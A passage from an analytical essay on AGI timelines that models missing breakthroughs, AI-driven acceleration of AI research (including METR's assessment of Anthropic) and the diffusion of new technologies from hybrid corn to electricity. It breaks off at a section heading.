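A simple model can turn these opinions into dates. Let k be the number of breakthroughs still missing, and suppose that they arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ a year. A long wait then makes the next one no more likely. The total wait for k breakthroughs follows a gamma distribution, and the chance that all of them arrive within t years is

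P = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The part after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than k arrive in time. At one breakthrough every five years, λ is 0.2, so over five years λt is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37. If one breakthrough is missing, the chance that it arrives in time is 1 − 0.37, or 63%. If two are missing, the sum in brackets is 2 and the chance that both arrive falls to 26%. If three are missing, the sum is 2.5 and the chance is 8%.

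| Breakthroughs missing | Median wait | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 3.5 years | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| Two | 8.4 years | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| Three | 13.4 years | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| Equal weight on each | – | 49% | 70% | 91% |

The table covers only the wait for breakthroughs. Even if no breakthroughs were missing, companies would still need time to develop and scale up the methods.

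The number of missing breakthroughs, k, matters more here than the rate at which breakthroughs happen. Raising k from zero to three lowers the chance of AGI within five years from 100% to 8%. If k is equally likely to be zero, one, two or three, halving the rate lowers the chance only from 49% to 37%, and doubling it raises the chance to 70%. Two people who agree on the rate could therefore still disagree by more than ten years about when AGI will arrive.

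Even if everyone knew k, the number of breakthroughs still missing, the wait could vary widely by chance. With one breakthrough missing, there is a 10% chance of waiting less than about six months and a 10% chance of waiting more than 11.5 years.

The model can also show what a forecast assumes. Suppose each of the three problems that Hassabis named in April needed its own breakthrough. A median wait of two and a half years would then require a breakthrough about every 11 months. His forecast makes more sense if he expects ordinary engineering to solve some of these problems, or research to go much faster than before.

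### What could change the rate?

In the gamma model, researchers in effect find the three missing pieces one after another. If separate teams searched for all three at once, and each search took five years on average, the median wait for the last one would be 7.9 years instead of 13.4. Each search would have a 63% chance of succeeding within five years, so the chance that all three did would be 0.63³, or 25%, instead of 8%. Searching in parallel works only if no discovery depends on another.

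The rate of breakthroughs may also rise as more people search for them. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years. Many pursue long-term ideas instead of immediate sales. More computing power for experiments should help too, because some ideas show their full value only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

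On the other hand, each new idea may be harder to find than the last. If the number of researchers and the work needed for each breakthrough both double, the rate of breakthroughs stays the same. The table shows the chance of making every missing breakthrough within five years if the rate starts at one per five years and then stays constant, doubles every five years, or halves every five years.

| Rate | One missing | Two missing | Three missing | Equal weight on none to three |
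|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 63% | 26% | 8% | 49% |
| Doubles every 5 years | 76% | 42% | 18% | 59% |
| Halves every 5 years | 51% | 16% | 4% | 43% |

The long-run difference is larger. If the rate doubles every five years, the median wait for three breakthroughs falls to 7.6 years. If it halves every five years, researchers would make only 1.4 more breakthroughs on average, however long they searched, and would have an 82% chance of never finding all three.

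AI itself could raise the rate far more. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says that limitations such as needing too much data will "melt away" relatively quickly once AI fully automates AI research. He thinks that this automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. If he is right, k hardly affects the date. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives only a 10% to 20% chance that AI will speed up its own research this much within three years without a large increase in computing power. His median date for full automation is 2040.

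### Which advances count?

The rate of one breakthrough every five years is an assumption, and history supports several other rates, depending on which advances count. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. If only these two count, the gap is a little over seven years. Adding GPT-3 (2020), which showed how much scale could achieve, and the training on human feedback behind ChatGPT (2022) shortens the average gap to 2.4 years. Someone who counts only the transformer, and sees reasoning models as a refinement of it, would find no breakthrough in the more than nine years since.

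If one breakthrough is missing, the median wait is 5.0 years with the longer gap and 1.7 years with the shorter one. If three are missing, the median waits are 19 and 6.5 years, respectively.

But a forecaster has to use the same standard for past and future advances. Anyone who counts smaller advances will find more in the past and should also expect more to be still needed. Three small breakthroughs at 2.4 years each take about as long on average as one large breakthrough at 7.25 years. Much of the apparent disagreement about the rate can therefore disappear once people agree on what they are counting.

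Even with an agreed standard, one gap between breakthroughs is too little data to estimate the average wait well. If breakthroughs arrive at random, a single gap of 7.25 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average wait of between 2 and almost 290 years.

Important advances are also hard to recognise when they appear. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer as a better method for machine translation. A missing piece of AGI may likewise already be in a published paper, as a method nobody has tried at scale. If so, the wait could be much shorter than the gaps between past breakthroughs suggest.

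### Estimating the date from the length of the search

Tom Davidson avoided counting breakthroughs in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew how long and how hard people had been trying to build it, but not how close they were. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

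Davidson treated each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial that could succeed or fail. If p is the chance he would have given to success in the first year, then after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is

1/(n + 1/p)

Every failure lowers this chance, because it suggests that AGI is harder than one might have thought. In the gamma model with a known rate, by contrast, failure teaches nothing. The chance of success at some point in the next m years is

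m/(n + m − 1 + 1/p)

To choose p, Davidson looked at how often people had achieved other ambitious goals, such as proving famous mathematical conjectures. His central value was 1/300. With that value, and after 64 failures by the start of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(64 + 15 + 300), or about 4%. The chance is 9% if p is 1/100 and 1.5% if p is 1/1,000.

The estimate depends heavily on p. Setting p to 1 turns the formula into Lindy's law, m/(n + m), and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 20%. The starting date matters little when p is small. Starting in 2012, when deep learning took off, would raise Davidson's 4% only to 5%.

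Counting each calendar year as one trial leaves out the growth in research effort. In other versions, Davidson counted a trial for each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. When these grow quickly, each year contains many trials, which raises the estimated chance of AGI in the near future. Weighing the different versions, he put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

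The estimate has become a poor forecast, though the absence of AGI so far is consistent with it. By the end of 2026, the calendar version will include 71 failures, and its probability of AGI in the nine years left before 2036 will have fallen to 2.4%. The formula gives this answer whether AI has barely improved since 2020 or has learned to prove theorems, because it counts any year without AGI as a failure. The version based on computing power at least reflects the faster pace of investment. The computing power used in the largest known training runs grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, which counts as about 740 trials in five years.

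Davidson intended the result as a starting point for people to adjust with evidence about AI's abilities, and current forecasts differ greatly from it. Even Erdil, the more sceptical guest on Patel's podcast, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. That is more than twice Davidson's probability, for a harder milestone and a date seven years earlier.

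## Could AI that does AI research make progress accelerate?

If AI took over AI research, each generation of systems could help build a better one, and the breakthroughs still needed for AGI might arrive much sooner than the gaps between past ones suggest. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

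Even full automation might not cause an explosion, so "unquestionably" was too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues point out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of something that more intelligence cannot replace.

### A model of the loop

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much computing power better methods save. A common model, which the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for innovation in general, is

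growth rate of A = c R^a A^(−b)

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a is the return to effort. If a is 0.5, doubling the effort makes A grow about 41% faster. The exponent b is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same effort produces about 29% slower growth once A has doubled.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire them and buy equipment. Now suppose that AI does all of it, and that software twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and

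growth rate of A = c A^(a−b)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. If a exceeds b, each doubling is faster than the last, and progress is superexponential. With a − b = 0.2, for example, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If b exceeds a, progress slows even though AI does all the work. With a − b = −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer. The table shows how long A takes to improve if the first doubling takes 12 months.

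| Doublings of A | Total improvement | a − b = 0.2 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 20 | about a million times | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Infinitely many | – | 7.7 years | Never | Never |

For the first few doublings the three paths are fairly close, so early data could hardly tell them apart. Later they differ enormously.

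Software cannot become infinitely good, because any useful computation takes at least some work. Adding a ceiling L to the model, using the logistic curve's term 1 − A/L, turns even the accelerating case into an S-curve. With a − b = 0.2, the percentage growth rate peaks when A reaches a sixth of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10 times today's quality, the rate rises only 3% above its starting value before it begins to fall. With a ceiling of 1,000 times today's quality, it reaches 2.3 times its starting value, and with a ceiling of a million times, it reaches 9 times. An "explosion" therefore requires both a strong feedback loop and a lot of room for improvement.

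Nobody knows how much more efficient AI software can become. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so there was plenty of room for improvement in 2019. Some parts of the software have limited room to improve, though. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

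### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on b. It found that research productivity had fallen in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. By the 2010s, sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

People often cite this result against an intelligence explosion, but it shows only that b is above zero. Acceleration depends on whether b is larger than a. When a technology improves at a steady rate, the growth in effort just makes up for the growing difficulty, so

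a/b = doublings of A / doublings of R

The number of chip researchers doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 20 times, so a/b is about 5. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if a chip twice as dense could have done twice as much research on its own successor.

For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year and that research effort grows at the same rate. This puts a/b at exactly 1, on the border between speeding up and slowing down. The figure for effort is plausible, since staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the number of chips about 3.3-fold. But estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.1-fold to 10-fold a year, so a/b could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1, which is too wide a range to tell which side of the border AI is on.

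### Bottlenecks

The model also assumes that AI can do every kind of research work. If AI instead made 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster but couldn't help with the other 20%, the work would take 28% as long, a 3.6-fold speed-up. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise this above fivefold. In AI research, the part left to humans may be "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying.

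Experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs. If labour and computing power matter equally, in the sense that

R = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

then 100 times as much AI labour on the same chips gives only 10 times the effort. A loop that runs on labour alone is then half as strong, and a/b would have to exceed 2, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. If experiments and ideas can't replace each other at all, extra AI labour soon adds nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far one can replace the other at AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

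Progress can also come in spurts, because AI helps with some kinds of research more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but does nothing for the other. The total cost falls by almost half, which may look like the start of an explosion, but then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs.

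Each of these points has an answer. Better judgment can make up for scarce chips, because a researcher who picks the right experiment doesn't need to run ten wrong ones. Anthropic compared Claude with its own researchers on decisions about what to do next. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips, although this part of the loop is slower because data centres take time to build. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But this is only weak support for acceleration, because Mowshowitz quotes METR's admission that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public report.

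### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help for capabilities to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. With a/b at 1, research effort must at least double each time A doubles. In past data, a doubling of A corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's total research effort by about 15%.

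To estimate the actual effect, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Evidence for any benefit was still inconclusive in February 2025, and Claude's ECI score had risen by 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, which was not yet enough to make the loop self-sustaining. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

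Their threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. The table repeats the calculation for three rates, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | a/b | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would be enough if algorithms improve tenfold a year. If AI has only doubled research effort over those 16 points, the gain is about 4% per point, which is not enough in any row.

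Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on their model but is much more sceptical. He argued in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, because progress needs exponentially more resources and ideas keep getting harder to find. In Cunningham and colleagues' central case, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. For Naam's factor to be right in that case, AI must have multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points, rather than by 4. That is possible, given how unreliable the survey is. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

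He also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report six weeks later of a doubled pace at Anthropic weakens his case. It does not refute his claim about the loop, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips, and a self-sustaining loop would have to speed up without those additions.

### How much faster do researchers work?

In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer models probably do speed programmers up, but the effect has become harder to measure. METR (2026) considers its follow-up experiment unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers AI helps most are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small. Some participants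 also ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to determine how long they spent on any one task.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and found that the company's internal survey was weak evidence too, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

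Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. But AI often writes longer code than people do, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

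In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index measures who does the work, so it can rise quickly even if the work doesn't speed up.

Even a large gain for each researcher has a much smaller effect on progress as a whole. Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power each account for half of progress, and that labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms. If the growth of computing power stays the same, then

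overall speed-up = (1 + √u)/2

where u is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour.

| Researchers' labour multiplied by | Algorithms improve | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9 | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 12 | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

This explains how Todd could conclude earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

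### The pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts instead with how fast the models improve. The main public evidence for the doubled pace is the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7-fold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

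Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on choices in the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also make the latest year look faster.

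METR guessed that AI now causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that alone does not show that AI was the cause. A new training method can also speed up progress, as it did in the previous acceleration, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

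*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimates to calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. METR's estimate is 1.9 times, and adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about 1.7. Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times gives 1.2 to 2.6. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had not expected such a speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast gave it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. In response, they moved their dates for automated AI research years earlier.

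Keeping up a doubled pace is harder than reaching it. Using much the same reasoning as in the table above, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must multiply researchers' labour by about 4 to 9 to double overall progress. But faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiplier has to keep growing. She thinks it may have to be about 10 after several months of accelerated progress, but stresses that this is very uncertain. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but the match could be a coincidence, since the poll is unreliable and the calculation is rough.

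To see why the multiplier must grow, suppose a and b are both 1 and research effort without AI triples every year. AI then suddenly makes algorithms improve twice as fast, but its help grows no further. After one year, algorithms improve only 1.2 times as fast as they would have without AI, and after two years only 1.06 times as fast. AI permanently raises the level of A, but the growth rate returns to normal. If METR is right that AI was causing most of the acceleration in October 2026, AI's help has probably been increasing. It may not keep increasing, because some of the recent growth may come from handing more tasks to AI, and that source runs out once AI does all of them. After that, only the difference between a and b matters.

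Anthropic has been more cautious in public. In August it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says a private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of research due to AI, though Mowshowitz says it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A true value of 1.7 would fit nearly all of these statements.

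By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He also defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up could help others go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team did not fully agree either.

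One year of data from one company is a short record for judging an acceleration. Mowshowitz, who expects very rapid progress in 2027, worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He points out that past observations are noisy, and that small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when things happen. In the model above, changing a − b from 0.2 to 0.1 lengthens the time for 20 doublings from 7.2 to 11.2 years.

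### Faster at what?

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the estimate may overstate the acceleration if progress on "messy" tasks has not sped up too.

Cunningham and colleagues show that such a split could last. In one of their models, AI has narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the loop could accelerate while broad capabilities improve at an ordinary pace. This could happen, for instance, if broad capabilities depend on data from real workplaces, which better algorithms can't supply. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems and redesign its own training software, but still learn new jobs slowly.

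AGI requires the broad capabilities, so in this case a doubled pace on Anthropic's index would bring AGI forward by less than a doubling of broad progress would. Broad progress could also speed up abruptly if a narrow system that searches for better algorithms found one that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning while in use.

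## How long does a new technology take to spread, and does that delay AGI?

Slow adoption delays AGI only if AGI is defined as a change in the economy. If AGI is defined as a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, it arrives when a laboratory builds the first such system, which could be years before most offices use it. The evidence for S-curves is strongest for how technologies spread after they are built.

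### Why adoption follows an S-curve

In the 1930s, American farmers began switching to hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed made by crossing selected lines. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the seed's share of corn land in each state and in smaller farming districts. Three numbers described each curve: when adoption took off, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. According to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, the curves accounted for at least 98% of the variation. In *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation* (1960), Griliches reported an S-shape almost everywhere, and again for combines, corn pickers and balers. This repetition is more convincing than the closeness of any one fit, because a logistic curve fits almost anything that rises smoothly from zero to a plateau.

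He explained the differences between areas largely by profit. Seed companies first entered the areas where they could sell a lot of seed at low cost, and farmers switched faster and more completely where hybrids raised their earnings most.

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards. He assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve, which makes the running total of adopters an S-curve. He set the percentages by cutting the bell curve at whole standard deviations, so they are a convention rather than a finding.

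Frank Bass supplied a mechanism in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Let F be the share of eventual adopters who already have the product. Then

F' = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Each year, people who have not yet adopted do so independently at rate p, and by imitation at rate qF, which rises as more people around them have the product. If p is zero, this is the logistic curve. If q is larger than p, new adoptions peak after

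ln(q/p)/(p + q)

years. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the peak comes after about 6.2 years. Nearly all the first buyers act independently, but at the peak imitation accounts for 85% of new adoptions.

| Years after launch | Share of eventual adopters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 6.2 | 46% |
| 8 | 65% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 15 | 97% |

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. *Diffusion of New Products* reports that the pattern has since recurred for many products in many countries. The model did poorly when Sood and colleagues used it to predict a technology's performance, which isn't limited by a fixed number of buyers.

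The speed of adoption varies much more than the shape of its curve. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives average values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 and of q from 0.38 to 0.53. Across those ranges, new adoptions could peak from 5 to more than 16 years after launch.

You also can't tell from an S-curve why people waited. A better seed will immediately win over farmers who held out because the old one wasn't profitable on their land, but it will do less to persuade farmers who are waiting to see how their neighbours do. Both reasons probably apply to AI, and AI models improve far more as they spread than seeds or refrigerators do. In *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, Knudson (1991) found that a model in which the ceiling on adoption could move and farmers could give up a variety fitted the spread of semi-dwarf wheat better than a fixed logistic curve.

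### Why the effects come later still

Buying a technology is often quicker than putting it to use, a point the economic historian Paul David (1990) made with electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations within a few years. Yet he found that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

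A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners stacked their factories on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which brought little benefit. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that the delay occurred because it was unprofitable to scrap plants that still worked.

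The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which became common in the 1920s. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same workers and equipment.

Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argued that such technologies need new buildings, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, which typically take "decades, rather than years" to put in place. He added that a good result isn't guaranteed, because firms also spend money on approaches that fail.

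Statistics can make the delay look worse than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) points out that much of the investment in adopting a new technology is intangible and that national accounts measure it badly. For example, a firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a year might assign ten of them to redesign its work around AI for a year, so output falls to 90. The next year everyone returns to production and output reaches 115. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, roughly tracing a J. If the accounts had counted the redesign as an investment worth ten units, measured productivity would have stayed level in the first year and risen by 15% in the second.

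Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level if you count the intangibles that go with computers. But a dip in productivity does not prove that a rise will follow, because a firm whose redesign fails also loses ten units in the first year.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They start from the premise that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate processes that move at different speeds. AI's benefits and harms come mostly from use, so faster invention does not by itself produce large effects.

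They then argue that products lag behind methods wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, took only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let them practise on the roads while they still drove badly. Many organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

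Adoption is slower still. In safety-critical work, regulation and professional caution limit its speed. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a sepsis-detection tool that used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

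Elsewhere, people and organisations need time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in those hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that large economic effects will take decades, as they did with electricity, however fast AI methods improve.

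The distinction between invention and use is sound, and the history supports it. The review of old statistical techniques is weaker evidence, because complex models may predict crime or child abuse little better than simple ones, in which case agencies had little reason to switch. If Griliches is right, slow adoption of an unprofitable technology is little guide to how quickly people would adopt a very profitable one.

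### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

Electricity needed power stations, wires and motors, but AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in 2026, less than four years after its launch. That is roughly 20% of the world's 6 billion internet users. The Bass curve above gives 19% after three and a half years and 23% after four, so ChatGPT has spread about as fast as a quickly adopted consumer product, though among far more people.

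Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered this point in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They write that "deployment is not diffusion", because access to a product reveals little about how much people use it or what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. They concede that instant access probably makes diffusion slightly faster. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in its first two months but had only about 200 million a year later. That number has since grown about sixfold, so the slowdown in growth was temporary.

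AI might also help firms adopt it. OpenAI currently sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations. A more capable AI could write the software itself, train the staff and learn a firm's unwritten rules by watching, but it could not repeal a law or force a hospital to trust AI. New firms could avoid some of the delay by organising around AI from the start, just as a new factory had no shafts and belts to scrap.

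AI also doesn't have to spread widely to have large effects. A few laboratories that use it to speed up their own research, as Anthropic appears to be doing, could build far more capable systems while most firms were still deciding how to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, because they think obstacles outside the technology would still limit what anyone could build and deploy. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's November report on Anthropic is therefore much more relevant to their thesis than another good benchmark score would be.

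*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, suggests that they may expect something like AGI within a few decades, which would make "normal" the wrong word. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such complaints that they compared AI to electricity from the beginning and never meant that AI's effects would be small.

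They also say that their prediction does not depend on AI progress stalling, so neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should affect support for their view. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. This view can be tested with data on AI use and profit, but not with benchmarks.

### Adoption in 2026

In the US Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. A logistic curve through these two points with a ceiling of 100% grows at a rate of about 0.38 a year, reaching 50% in late 2029 and 90% in 2035. If the ceiling were 50%, adoption would already be close to its inflection point. Two survey results are too few to show which ceiling is right, and an error of one percentage point in either would change the dates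 by years.

Electric motors rose from about 5% to 50% of factory power in two decades, which corresponds to a growth rate of about 0.15 a year. AI seems to be spreading among firms two and a half times as fast, but the measures differ. David's figure is the share of factory power that electric motors supplied, while the Census figure counts every firm that uses AI, even for a single task.

Profits have changed less. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. We would expect a delay like this under the J-curve, but we would also expect it if agents are not worth much yet. The 37% is a share of firms, so it would not reflect growing profits at firms that had already reported an effect.

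Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and faster coding does not speed up those steps. Like a factory that bought an electric motor but kept the belts, a firm that gives its programmers AI and changes nothing else will probably get only part of the benefit.

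So far, these figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion well. But they cover only a few years and mostly concern AI that still needs close supervision, so they cannot show how quickly firms would adopt a system that could do a whole job.

### What slow diffusion does to the date

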